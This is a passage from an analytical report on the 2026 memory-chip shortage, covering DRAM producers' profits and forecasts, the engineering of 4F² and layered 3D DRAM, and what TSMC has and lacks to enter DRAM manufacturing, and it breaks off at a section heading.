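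Prices are still rising, however, and profits have risen with them. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the third quarter, a margin of 80 per cent. Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won, a margin of 72 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Its memory business alone probably had a higher margin, because analysts in Seoul believe that the division's logic and foundry businesses are losing money.

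Micron's gross margin was 87 per cent in the quarter that ended on 3 September, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). That is above the 80 per cent that TSMC's chairman said in June he envied. Micron's margin on consumer memory was 88 per cent even though it shipped less of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. CXMT's gross margin was higher, at 89.5 per cent, although its technology is less advanced than Micron's and it sells hardly any HBM. Such margins therefore owe more to the shortage than to engineering.

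The producers say their output is sold out for years ahead, but they mean different things by it. SK hynix said on 28 October that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. According to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026), signed long-term agreements cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim depends on purchases that customers are still negotiating, and SK hynix wants to keep some capacity free to respond to the market.

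Samsung said it had sold all of its HBM for 2027, had signed long-term memory agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. Parekh makes the broader claim that Samsung is sold out through 2027. Micron had commitments for more than 75 per cent of its 2027 output. Nvidia and other large buyers are competing for the remaining supply, little of which is HBM.

### How long the producers expect the shortage to last

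SK hynix gives the latest date for the end of the shortage. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told reporters in Indiana on 27 August that he expected it to last until the end of 2030 (Borecraft, *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of*, 2026). The company repeated that year in its October results (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). It argues that each new process is harder to introduce and each new fab takes years, while data centres keep growing. It expects the amount of DRAM the market can buy to grow by around 25 per cent in 2027 (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026).

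Samsung expects supply to remain tight in 2028, citing the opinions of several market research firms. Micron expects supply to be much tighter in its 2027 and 2028 financial years (roughly September 2026 to August 2028) than in 2026. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said he could not see when supply and demand would balance again, even with the cleanrooms the industry plans to add.

Parekh also attributes to Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK hynix, a forecast that memory supply will fall short of demand by 20 per cent or more through 2030. The date agrees with what SK hynix's managers have said, but they are hardly an independent source, since Chey heads the group. The size of the gap is harder to check. SK hynix told analysts that its customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. That would be a far larger gap, but HBM is the scarcest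 part of the market. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order also have a reason to ask for more than they need, and to ask several producers at once.

All these forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers believe them, because a buyer who expects scarcity until 2030 will sign a five-year contract and pay a deposit. But the producers are also investing in new fabs, which suggests they believe the forecasts themselves, since a fab pays off only if there is demand for its output several years later. SK hynix is speeding up construction of the fab buildings at Yongin and Cheongju in South Korea, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박. It would have less reason to keep that flexibility if it were certain the shortage would last until 2030.

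### What could end the shortage sooner

CXMT is the producer most likely to add supply that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron don't control. Telecomlive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone* (2026) puts its share of DRAM revenue at 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. That share rose to 10 per cent in the second quarter and fell to 9 per cent in the third. Its third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, though much of the increase came from higher prices. CXMT is also moving into more valuable products. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that its revenue from servers has passed its revenue from mobile devices for the first time. According to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026), the company plans to introduce a denser DRAM cell around the end of 2026 and to grow further in 2027.

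If CXMT's share of the world's bits is close to its 9 per cent share of revenue, raising its output by half in one year would add roughly 4.5 per cent to world supply. SK hynix expects the market to grow by around 25 per cent in 2027, so the extra output would cover less than a fifth of one year's growth. That could lower the price of ordinary memory, especially in China, and end the shortage some months sooner. It would have little effect on HBM, where Counterpoint expects Samsung and SK hynix to pull further ahead as they ship more HBM4.

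CXMT's history also suggests how long a newcomer needs. It began production in 2019 and took about seven years to reach roughly a tenth of the market, with generous state support, a large home market and, at the end, the highest memory prices in decades. TSMC might be quicker because it is a far more capable chipmaker than CXMT was in 2016, but it would be starting with a type of memory that nobody yet makes in quantity.

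The new fabs of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could add much more supply than CXMT. Some will come early. SK hynix expects M15X, its newest fab in Cheongju, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and TrendForce thinks Micron's Tongluo site could raise output in 2027. Counterpoint doesn't expect the main new fabs to start production before 2028, so they would make little difference to the forecasts for 2027 and the first half of 2028. If they start on time and their yields rise quickly, the shortage could ease in 2029, a year or more before SK hynix's date. SK hynix argued in October that more investment and fabs do not automatically mean more supply, because HBM takes up so much of each wafer. The 10,000-wafer example supports this as long as customers keep asking for HBM.

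If orders for HBM fell by half and producers returned the wafers to ordinary DRAM, each bit of HBM they gave up would make room for three ordinary bits, at the three-to-one ratio. The supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by about 14 per cent without any new fabs. Demand for server memory would probably be falling at the same time, because the data centres that buy HBM also buy ordinary DRAM. Fabs that producers had ordered during the boom would then open during a glut, much as in earlier cycles.

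A sharp cut in AI spending is the greatest risk to the forecasts of when the shortage will end, because they all assume that this spending will keep growing fast. SK hynix expects the large cloud companies to increase their investment by more than 60 per cent in 2027, and Samsung expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach a record that year. A sharp cut could end the shortage within months.

Kwak thinks the next downturn will be milder than past ones because producers now make more memory to particular customers' specifications and don't build up large stocks of identical chips. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) likewise suggests that long-term agreements may dampen the industry's swings. The firm, which analyses the chip industry, expects the three large producers to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

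These agreements have not yet been through a downturn. Micron's 26 contracts oblige customers to pay whether or not they take the memory, and the company puts the outstanding orders at about $150 billion. Customers have committed $32 billion in advance, about a fifth of that amount, mostly in cash deposits. If memory prices fell by half, as they have in past gluts, a customer might spend less by giving up its deposit and buying elsewhere than by honouring the contract. Micron would then have to choose between suing some of its largest customers and renegotiating.

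## How 3D DRAM works and when it could be mass-produced

For five decades, DRAM makers have packed more memory into each chip mainly by shrinking the cells. Each further reduction now yields a smaller gain and costs more, so Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are working on chips with several layers of cells. Published prototypes have at most eight layers, but a chip that beats flat DRAM on cost will probably need several dozen or more. Mass production is therefore unlikely before the early 2030s, at TSMC or anywhere else. It could come sooner if the reported project is about bonding finished memory chips together, which some companies and journalists also call 3D DRAM.

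### Why the flat cell is hard to shrink

The transistor in a DRAM cell is a switch between the capacitor and the bit line, a long wire that the cell shares with hundreds of others. A second wire, the word line, turns on all the transistors in a row at once. To read a cell, the chip charges the bit line to half the supply voltage (VDD) and then turns on the transistor. If the cell holds a 1, its capacitor starts at the full supply voltage, and charge flows onto the bit line until both are at the same voltage.

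Let Cs be the capacitance of the cell, meaning the charge it holds per volt, and Cb that of the bit line. The total charge stays the same, so the new voltage V follows from:

(Cs + Cb) × V = Cs × VDD + Cb × VDD/2

Subtracting the bit line's starting voltage, VDD/2, gives the read signal:

ΔV = (VDD/2) × Cs ÷ (Cs + Cb)

A cell that holds a 0 lowers the bit line's voltage by the same amount. An amplifier at the end of the line compares this voltage with that of an idle neighbouring line, enlarges the difference and writes the full value back into the cell.

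Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM*, put the cell at 4 femtofarads (millionths of a billionth of a farad) and the bit line at 20 in D1b, a recent Samsung process. At a supply of 1.1 volts:

ΔV = 0.55 × 4 ÷ (4 + 20) = 0.092 volts, or 92 millivolts

With a capacitor half as large:

ΔV = 0.55 × 2 ÷ (2 + 20) = 0.050 volts, or 50 millivolts

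Leakage and electrical noise use up part of this signal. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, D1b has 54 millivolts left, which suggests that it loses nearly 40. If the losses stayed the same, the smaller capacitor would leave only about 12 millivolts, and small differences between amplifiers could then cause a 1 to be read as a 0.

The capacitor must keep most of its capacitance as the cell shrinks. Capacitance depends on surface area, and a cylinder half as wide must be twice as tall to have the same surface. DRAM capacitors are already about 1,000 nanometres tall and only tens of nanometres wide (Patel, Koch and Tanj, *The Memory Wall*, 2024). Etching a hole this deep and narrow straight down and coating its walls evenly is difficult even for the best equipment available. A thinner capacitor insulator would also raise the capacitance, but it would leak more. Shorter bit lines would strengthen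 the signal by lowering their capacitance (Cb), but the chip would then need more amplifiers, which take space from the cells.

As a result, DRAM density is growing more slowly. It rose about a hundredfold per decade in the best years but only doubled in the decade before 2024, by Patel and colleagues' estimate. Bertolazzi (2024), of the market research firm Yole, estimates faster growth, with density doubling every four years, but this is still slower than in the industry's early phase, when he shows it quadrupling every three years.

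### The 4F² cell and the dispute over it

Before they stack cells, some producers want to try one more single-layer design, the 4F² cell. F is the width of the narrowest line or gap a process can make. A line and the gap beside it take up 2F, so the smallest possible cell where two sets of wires cross measures 2F by 2F, or 4F². DRAM has used 6F² cells since 2007. The transistor lies flat in a 6F² cell but stands upright in a 4F² cell, with the bit line below it and the capacitor on top.

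A 4F² cell is a third smaller, so in theory 50 per cent more cells fit into the same area. The whole chip shrinks by less, because amplifiers and other circuits also take up space. If cells covered 60 per cent of a chip, shrinking them by a third would make the chip only 20 per cent smaller. CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said on 10 October 2026 that its 4F² chips would be about 30 per cent smaller than mainstream ones, according to 鲍 in *正面回应长鑫4F2突破，美光CTO：3D DRAM“长期更可扩展和成本效益”*. CXMT is presumably also saving space elsewhere, for example by moving control circuits under the cells.

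Packing the cells closer together also makes them harder to read. *First Demonstration of Flip DRAM from Process, Architecture to System* (2026), a paper proposing an even smaller 2F² cell, describes how neighbouring bit lines disturb each other in a 4F² array. The amplifiers don't all switch on at the same instant, so a line already at full strength can overwhelm the weak signal on the line next to it, and the chip then reads the wrong value. The worst case is a cell holding a 1 among neighbours holding 0.

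Micron has given up on 4F² DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*. Its technology chief, Scott DeBoer, said at a company event on 21 October that Micron had invented the design, evaluated it over the years and decided against it because it added complexity and cost. 鲍 makes the technical argument that the spacing of the capacitors determines how many bits fit on a chip, so rearranging the transistors beneath them achieves little if the capacitors can't move closer together.

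CXMT may still be right to use the upright transistor. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on a wafer, so it has trouble shrinking F. In 2023 it presented a 4F² design with an F of 18 nanometres. Each cell takes up 4 × 18² = 1,296 square nanometres, and a producer using 6F² would need an F of 14.7 nanometres to match that. Micron can already make narrow lines, and its capacitors are close to their limit, but CXMT's lines are wider, so the upright transistor gives it a way to catch up.

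Samsung's plan is harder to reconcile with Micron's argument. In research cited by 鲍, the bank UBS expects Samsung to start mass production of its next 6F² process, 1d, in 2027 and to introduce 4F² with the following process, 0a, by the end of 2028. Samsung reportedly wants to relieve the problems caused by tall, thin capacitors, but at equal density each capacitor gets the same area under either layout. 4F² does allow wider lines, since F can be 22 per cent larger for a cell of the same size (the square root of 6 ÷ 4 is about 1.22). Samsung may value the wider lines more than its reported aim suggests.

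SK hynix presented its own version, with a vertical gate, at a conference in Kyoto in June 2025. DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026) describes Samsung and SK hynix as following different development paths from both Micron and CXMT.

Neither Micron nor CXMT is impartial. DeBoer was responding to investors alarmed by CXMT's announcement, and CXMT needs customers to believe that it can catch up. CXMT has validated engineering samples, according to DIGITIMES, but samples are little evidence of cost or yield. On 6 December, EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options* still put CXMT's first samples of 4F² DDR5, the standard type of server and PC memory, at the end of 2026. The Japanese bank Nomura expects volume production in 2027 or 2028, so buyers should know by about then whether Micron was right.

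If 4F² works, the established producers can keep improving flat chips for longer, and TSMC's 3D DRAM would have to compete with denser and cheaper memory than today's. If it fails, they will have to move to layered cells sooner, and TSMC would be competing with them while they are still learning how to make those cells.

### Building memory in layers

In a layered chip, each cell lies on its side. The capacitor, which stands upright in a flat chip, is a horizontal tube with the transistor at one end, and the manufacturer stacks many of these cells on top of each other. Patel, Koch and Xie (2024), in *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking*, estimate that this could need half as much lithography as flat DRAM but far more etching and deposition (laying down thin films). It needs less lithography because the manufacturer shapes many layers at once. If each layer had to be patterned separately,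 a hundred layers would cost almost a hundred times as much as one.

To make 3D DRAM, Samsung and SK hynix first grew alternating crystal layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. The silicon later becomes the transistors, while the silicon-germanium only holds the silicon sheets apart until engineers remove it. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so each silicon-germanium layer is under strain, which builds up as the stack grows. Too much strain causes faults in the crystal, through which charge leaks. In 2025, researchers at the Belgian research centre imec and Ghent University reported growing 120 pairs of layers on a full-size wafer. That removes one doubt about tall stacks, but the researchers did not build any memory in the layers.

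Other groups avoid the crystal problem by depositing oxide semiconductors, which need no perfect crystal underneath and are already used in screens. Transistors made from these materials leak very little, but their electrical properties can drift with use, and developers of such cells have been testing for this.

Machines then etch narrow openings through the whole stack. In the design by Lee and colleagues, the stack of 137 silicon layers is 9.6 micrometres high, almost ten times the height of today's capacitors. If an opening narrows or bends, the cells at the bottom are smaller than those at the top. All the cells still have to work with the same voltages and hold their charge until the next refresh, so the worst layer limits the whole chip.

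Engineers then have to form the transistors and capacitors sideways from inside these openings. Chemicals eat away the silicon-germanium and leave thin silicon sheets. Gases then coat part of each sheet with the gate, which switches the transistor on and off, and line the far end with the capacitor's metal and insulating films. The gases have to travel down a deep hole and then along a narrow tunnel. A film that is too thin at the far end leaks, and one that closes the entrance too early leaves an incomplete capacitor. Etching sideways also eats into the transistors. One common method leaves the channel, which carries the current, only 40 nanometres wide. Lee and colleagues propose cutting long trenches instead of separate holes, which would leave a channel 70 nanometres wide.

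In a flat chip, stray positive charge drains from the transistors into the silicon wafer. The thin sheets in a 3D stack don't touch the wafer, so the charge collects in them and makes it easier for the capacitors to leak. Cho, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Row Hammer Effect and Floating Body Effect*, simulated repeated reads of one row in a small five-layer array, which in flat DRAM can corrupt the rows next to it. Layered cells at first looked much more robust than flat ones, but when the simulation included the trapped charge, cells directly above or below that row lost far more of their stored charge. Thinner sheets and a different gate metal reduced the leakage, so the problem looks manageable, though thinner sheets are harder to make evenly.

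The manufacturer then has to connect the cells. In the most common design, the bit lines run vertically through all the layers and the word lines run horizontally. The layers end in a staircase at the edge of the array so a separate contact can reach each one. Adding layers lengthens the connections and the staircase, which stores no data. *GenDRAM* (2026), a paper on using 3D DRAM for computing, notes that layers farther from the control circuits respond more slowly and proposes keeping the most frequently used data in the fast layers.

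Longer vertical bit lines also raise Cb, and the read signal shrinks again. Lee and colleagues add a small switch at the top of each bit line so that the amplifier is connected only to the line it needs. With these switches the effective Cb is 6.6 femtofarads, against 20 in flat D1b. By the formula:

ΔV = 0.55 × 4 ÷ (4 + 6.6) = 0.208 volts, or 208 millivolts

The simulated margin after losses is 130 millivolts with silicon transistors and 189 with oxide transistors, compared with 54 for flat D1b. At the full 137 layers, disturbance between cells reduces the silicon margin to 70 millivolts. In simulation, then, a layered chip can be easier to read than a flat one, but nobody has yet measured this on an array of that height.

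Building the memory involves long periods of heat that would damage finished logic, so most designs put the control circuits (amplifiers and drivers) on a separate wafer and attach it last. Hybrid bonding joins the two wafers copper to copper, without solder. If every bit line had its own connection to an amplifier, the copper pads would have to sit 0.26 micrometres apart, which Lee and colleagues consider prohibitive. Their switches let several bit lines share a pad, increasing the spacing to 0.75 micrometres, which they judge manufacturable.

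Makers of flash memory already bond wafers this way. Choe (2025), who analyses memory chips at TechInsights, reports that the wafers can be misaligned or under mechanical stress, polishing can leave hollows, and dirt can keep the surfaces apart. Faults on the two wafers also add up, because manufacturers can't remove the bad chips before bonding. If 90 per cent of the memory chips and 95 per cent of the logic chips worked, only about 86 per cent of the pairs would, even with perfect bonding.

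### How many layers it takes

A 3D DRAM cell takes up much more of the wafer than a conventional cell, because its capacitor lies horizontally and it needs openings and vertical wires beside it. A chip with only two or three layers would therefore store less data than an ordinary chip of the same size.

The design by Lee and colleagues shows where the balance lies. It stores 2.6 gigabits per square millimetre, about six times as much as D1b, with 137 layers of silicon cells or 87 layers of oxide cells. If capacity rises in step with the number of layers, matching D1b takes:

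silicon: 137 ÷ 6 = 22.8, so 23 layers

oxide: 87 ÷ 6 = 14.5, so 15 layers

Each silicon cell needs roughly 23 times the area of a flat one. The oxide design needs less area per cell because engineers can etch its cells apart with less waste.

Matching the density of a flat chip doesn't match its cost, since a layered wafer needs more processing and will probably have more faults at first. The number of layers needed for an equal cost per bit is:

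layers = (area of a layered cell ÷ area of a flat cell) × (wafer cost ratio ÷ yield ratio)

If a layered wafer costs twice as much as a flat one and its yield is 80 per cent of the flat wafer's, the number of layers needed rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5, to about 57 for silicon and 36 for oxide.

Flat chips will also have improved by then. Micron expects its next process, 1δ, to increase density by around 25 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*. Three such steps would nearly double the density of flat DRAM (1.25³ = 1.95) and raise the figures to about 110 layers for silicon and 70 for oxide. The cost and yield ratios are guesses, but the results are close to developers' plans. Lee and colleagues list an imec plan with 100 layers in its first generation, 150 in its second and 200 in its third, and a Chinese design with about 72.

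### Prototypes and target dates

The prototypes are still far below these numbers. Lee and colleagues compared the main ones that use a transistor and a capacitor in each cell:

| Developer | Year presented | Layers of cells | Transistor material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2023 | 6 | Silicon |
| SK hynix | 2024 | 5 | Silicon |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences and the memory institute SAMT | 2024 | 4 | Oxide |
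| imec | 2025 | 3 | Silicon |
| Kioxia | 2025 | 8 | Oxide |

The layer count is a poor measure of how close each developer is to a product, because a group may need only three layers to study transistors. A better indication is that, according to Lee and colleagues, none of the five developers published quantitative results on how its array performed. Readers can't tell from papers on individual cells how many of a billion cells would work. The producers may know more than they publish, since they have good reason to hide promising results from each other.

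Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, has no DRAM business, so its eight layers suggest that experience with stacked flash helps. *Stratum* (2025), a paper on using layered DRAM to run AI models, argues that 3D DRAM should follow the same path as flash, which has grown beyond 400 layers. The comparison is encouraging for deep etching and deposition, but flash cells are easier to stack. They store charge inside the transistor, so they need no separate capacitor, and they work with transistors that would be far too slow and leaky for DRAM.

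Even so, stacked flash took six years to reach mass production. Toshiba presented the idea in 2007, and Samsung began mass-producing a 24-layer version in 2013. If 3D DRAM takes as long after Samsung's six-layer prototype of 2023, mass production would start in 2029, which is probably the earliest plausible date for any producer.

Company statements suggest a later date. Micron is developing two generations of 3D DRAM, but DeBoer said in October that he had "confidence in several more planar nodes", meaning more generations of flat DRAM. Micron plans to start mass production of 1δ in the second half of 2027 and has named three flat processes to follow it. If it introduces one every two years, the last would arrive in about 2033. Micron could switch sooner, since UBS thinks it is developing flat and 3D DRAM in parallel so that it can choose between them once the costs are clearer.

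Patel and colleagues reported that a Micron speaker at a December 2023 conference suggested, with many caveats, that the move to 3D DRAM would come within ten years, and showed an imec roadmap that placed it between 2030 and 2035. TrendForce's *The Quiet Beginning of the 3D DRAM Market Share Battle* (2024) cited industry insiders who also expected mass production after 2030. These forecasts are almost three years old, but nothing the producers said in 2026 brings the date forward. Nomura doesn't expect 3D DRAM to have a material effect before 2028, the end of the period it looked at.

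Samsung and SK hynix have prototypes but have been less open than Micron about when they would turn them into products. CXMT isn't among the developers that Lee and colleagues compared, and its public plans are for 4F² DRAM.

Samsung's work on 4F² gives a rough idea of how long TSMC might need. Samsung set up a team in May 2023 to bring 4F² to mass production and is aiming for the end of 2028, about five and a half years later. Samsung already had the world's largest DRAM business when it started, and 4F² is easier to make than 3D DRAM because it has a single layer of cells. If TSMC began in November 2026 and took the same amount of time, it would reach mass production in the middle of 2032. TSMC might gain time by hiring DRAM engineers or licensing a design, but the prototypes suggest no finished design exists to license.

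### When "3D DRAM" means bonded chips

People also use the term 3D DRAM for stacks of ordinary flat chips. TrendForce's 2024 overview counts Samsung's method of connecting twelve finished chips with vertical wires as part of the company's 3D DRAM research. It also includes a Japanese design with processors on top of a stack of memory chips. Samsung has also used the label "3D" for the upright transistor of a 4F² cell. Patel and colleagues find this misleading because such a chip has only one layer of cells.

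Several companies want to go beyond HBM by putting memory directly on or under a processor instead of beside it. Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM* reports that Micron is developing two such products, one for data centres and one for smaller devices. According to 鲍, Micron is working with foundries on the data-centre version, which it calls vertical HBM. D-Matrix, an American chip start-up, showed an AI accelerator stacked on custom DRAM at the Hot Chips 2026 conference.

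Hybrid bonding fits more connections into the same area than HBM's vertical wires do. *GenDRAM* puts the spacing at about 10 micrometres for HBM's wires and about 1 micrometre for hybrid bonds. On a square grid, that makes 10,000 connections per square millimetre for HBM and a million for hybrid bonding. The drawback is that a processor heats the memory on top of it. Warm capacitors lose their charge faster, so the chip has to refresh them more often.

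TSMC would have less to learn if it bonded chips than if it built layered cells. Its packaging business already does something close to bonding, whereas layered DRAM would require a completely new cell process.

The press accounts suggest that TSMC's "3D DRAM" means layered cells rather than bonded chips, but they all rely on The Information's two unnamed sources, who may have used the term as loosely as the industry does. Hsu Kuo-chin's job in advanced packaging is only weak evidence for bonded chips, because a layered chip also needs hybrid bonding to attach its control circuits.

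The reported plan to build or buy memory fabs is more informative, because TSMC wouldn't need one to bond chips from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. If the report is right, TSMC intends to make the memory cells itself, though they wouldn't have to be layered. It could make flat DRAM to Nvidia's specifications and bond it directly to a processor. That product would suit Hsu's experience, justify the fab and be ready years before layered DRAM, and a source could easily describe it as 3D DRAM. Based on their wording, the reports are still slightly more likely to mean layered cells.

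The timetables differ by several years. Bonded stacks are already sold as HBM, and Micron plans to release HBM4E in 2027 and HBM6 in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets*. Hybrid bonding for stacks of sixteen or more chips has taken longer than its supporters hoped because thin chips are never perfectly flat. Still, TSMC could plausibly bond memory to processors in volume before 2030 if an established producer supplied the memory chips.

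TSMC would need longer to make its own flat DRAM. CXMT took three years from its founding to its first production, even with acquired technology. At a similar pace, TSMC would make its first flat chips at the end of 2029. Its 3D chips would follow in 2032 or later and would have to compete with whatever the established producers could make by then.

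## What TSMC has and lacks for making DRAM

TSMC has the money, the packaging plants and part of the transistor technology it would need for 3D DRAM. It lacks a modern capacitor process, a chip design, licences to the established producers' patents and spare factory space. Even with its money, TSMC can't quickly acquire the capacitor process, so its layered DRAM would probably arrive in 2032 or later, after SK hynix expects the shortage to end. TSMC also has a financial reason to hesitate, because a DRAM wafer earns far less than an advanced logic wafer in an ordinary year, though it earns more at autumn 2026 prices.

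### What TSMC would bring

TSMC's clearest strength is in joining chips. It has sold hybrid bonding since 2022, when AMD began using it to attach extra memory to its processors, and it lists at least six advanced packaging fabs in Taiwan. Layered DRAM would need much finer bonds than those early AMD products. Their copper pads sat about 9 micrometres apart, while the design by Lee and colleagues needs a spacing of 0.75 micrometres.

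TSMC also has experience with a suitable transistor. Its 2-nanometre process uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate wraps around thin silicon sheets. TSMC makes these sheets from the same alternating crystal layers that Samsung and SK hynix use for 3D DRAM. A Samsung design for layered DRAM, featured at the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip technology conference, uses the same kind of transistor with a horizontal capacitor beside it. TSMC has therefore mass-produced something close to the transistor half of the cell. But its logic transistors have only a few sheets each, and a competitive DRAM chip would need dozens of layers.

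Several TSMC patents cover DRAM cells. *High-density 3D-dram cell with scaled capacitors* (Manfrini and Lin, 2022) describes transistor channels between metal gates that rise from the silicon. TSMC applied for that patent in November 2020, so its engineers were thinking about 3D DRAM six years before Nvidia's reported request. *Vertical DRAM structure and method* (Yu, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes transistors along the sides of an upright structure. *Vertical heterostructure semiconductor memory cell and methods for making the same* (Doornbos and Van Dal, 2024) describes a cell built around a nanowire. A fourth patent, by Chiang, describes a capacitor that sits partly in a trench and partly above it.

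"Vertical" in these patents can mean a single layer of upright transistors, as in a 4F² cell, so some of them may not cover layered memory. A patent also doesn't show that anyone can make the cell cheaply or reliably. TSMC's patents may be more useful in negotiations than as evidence that it can make DRAM, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are developing similar structures and might want to license them.

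TSMC can easily afford a memory fab. It ended 2025 with more than $90 billion in cash and securities, and in January 2026 it planned to invest $52–56 billion that year.

Nvidia would be an ideal first customer because it could buy the whole output of a large fab. But nobody has reported a deposit or a guaranteed price, so Nvidia is interested but not yet committed.

### The memory TSMC used to make

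TSMC made memory for other companies from its early years. By 1994 it ran several processes for logic and memory, according to the company history *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd* on Encyclopedia.com. Besides the ordinary DRAM that 서 mentions, it made SRAM, which holds each bit in a small loop of transistors and needs no capacitor. TSMC (1996) announced volume production of SRAM on its 0.35-micron process in June 1996. So its "memory" revenue can't all be counted as DRAM.

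Memory made up 18 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 1998, according to TSMC's *Fourth Quarter Results for the Period Ended December 31, 1998* (1999). That was about NT$9 billion, or $270 million at the time. The share fell to 9 per cent in the fourth quarter, which implies an average of about 21 per cent over the first three. Companies without fabs accounted for 71 per cent of TSMC's total revenue that year, and chipmakers with their own fabs for 27 per cent.

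TSMC also held a large stake in Vanguard International Semiconductor, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, which cost it NT$1.4 billion in investment losses in 1998. Cadence's *Taiwan* (2009), a blog post by a former employee of Vanguard's American design arm, describes what went wrong. In September 1999 Vanguard had four or five DRAM designs running on five different processes, all developed in-house, and none worked well enough. In December the board gave up on this approach. Vanguard dismissed its Californian designers, bought a process and finished chip designs from Mitsubishi, and had them running by about mid-2000.

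By buying a working process, Vanguard did in roughly half a year what its own engineers had failed to do. TSMC could do the same for flat DRAM if someone sold it a process, but not for 3D DRAM, because nobody has a finished process to sell.

In August 1999 TSMC bought 32 per cent of Acer Semiconductor Manufacturing, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, because customers wanted more logic chips than TSMC could produce. Taipei Times (1999) reported in November that TSMC was turning the DRAM plant into a dedicated foundry. TSMC took over the rest of the company in June 2000.

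TSMC told American regulators in its *Form 20-F* for 2003 that it had limited memory to a set percentage of its sales, and it credited this policy with protecting it from "precipitous price drops". Memory's share of revenue fell from 11.8 per cent in 2001 to 1.5 per cent in 2003, then rose to 8.6 per cent in 2004. By then TSMC offered SRAM and flash but listed no process for standalone DRAM chips.

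TSMC continued to make embedded DRAM, which puts DRAM cells on the same chip as logic. It had introduced this on its 0.25-micron process and later made the graphics memory for Microsoft's Xbox 360 games console. It described an 80-megabit design for that generation, with a two-hundredth of the capacity of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip today. More than a dozen customer products used its 90-nanometre embedded DRAM by March 2007, when TSMC (2007) announced a working 65-nanometre version. TSMC has therefore made DRAM cells itself, contrary to Notarianni's account.

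TSMC (2008) reported that memory made up 2 per cent of its wafer sales in the first quarter of 2008, down from 4 per cent a year earlier. The third-quarter figures in TSMC's *Form 6-K* (2008) no longer listed memory, probably because TSMC had moved it into "industrial/others". In April 2008, TSMC had put industrial/others at 5 per cent of sales for the last quarter of 2007 and memory at 3 per cent. When TSMC (2009) republished that quarter's figures, industrial/others was 8 per cent and the remaining categories were unchanged. Some memory production may therefore have continued after TSMC stopped reporting it separately in 2008, but its standalone DRAM business had ended years earlier.

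Little of TSMC's old DRAM process knowledge is still useful, because DRAM technology changes quickly. Producers that used trench capacitors, which are etched down into the silicon, had 23 per cent of the market in 2006 and 8 per cent in 2008, according to TrendForce's *Major events in the 2008 DRAM industry* (2009), and the method soon disappeared. TSMC's last DRAM cells date from that period. TSMC still has experience of fitting memory into a foundry business and of how badly DRAM prices can fall.

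### What TSMC lacks

TSMC's most serious gap is in making DRAM capacitors. It etches deep capacitors into some of the silicon bases on which it mounts AI processors, to steady the power supply, but these can be far larger than DRAM capacitors and still work with a little leakage. TSMC would need to develop the insulating films, etching and tests for DRAM almost from scratch.

TSMC also needs a DRAM chip design. DRAM designers fit the amplifiers to the cells' actual signal and leakage, and add spare rows to replace faulty ones. They can't finish this work until the process is stable, and process engineers need test chips from the designers to find faults. TSMC doesn't design chips for sale, and Nvidia designs processors, so one of them would have to build a DRAM design team or license designs from a memory maker.

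Patent licences would be easier for TSMC to get than they were for CXMT. Patents generally expire twenty years after the application, so TSMC can freely use methods for which the incumbents filed patents before late 2006. It could offer its own patents in exchange for licences to newer methods, and SK hynix and Micron want to stay on good terms with the company that makes their base dies. Neither has to license a competitor, though, and if either refused, TSMC could face lawsuits in the United States, Nvidia's home market.

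TSMC could hire engineers in Taiwan, where Micron's operations, which Hsu Kuo-chin used to run, and the local producers Nanya and Winbond employ thousands of people who know DRAM. Hiring them carries a legal risk. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, recruited engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, and some brought confidential files with them. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in the United States and paid a $60 million fine. TSMC would have to keep its new employees from using anything that belongs to Micron, which would slow the work.

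The shortage of factory space affects TSMC's main business too. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for its 3-nanometre chips for about two years, because it had to build more cleanrooms before it could install machines. They expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, and AI to take 86 per cent of the output in 2027. They also estimated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 could instead supply about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Nvidia would therefore gain little if TSMC used this space to make DRAM, and a memory project would need its own building.

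### Building a fab or converting one

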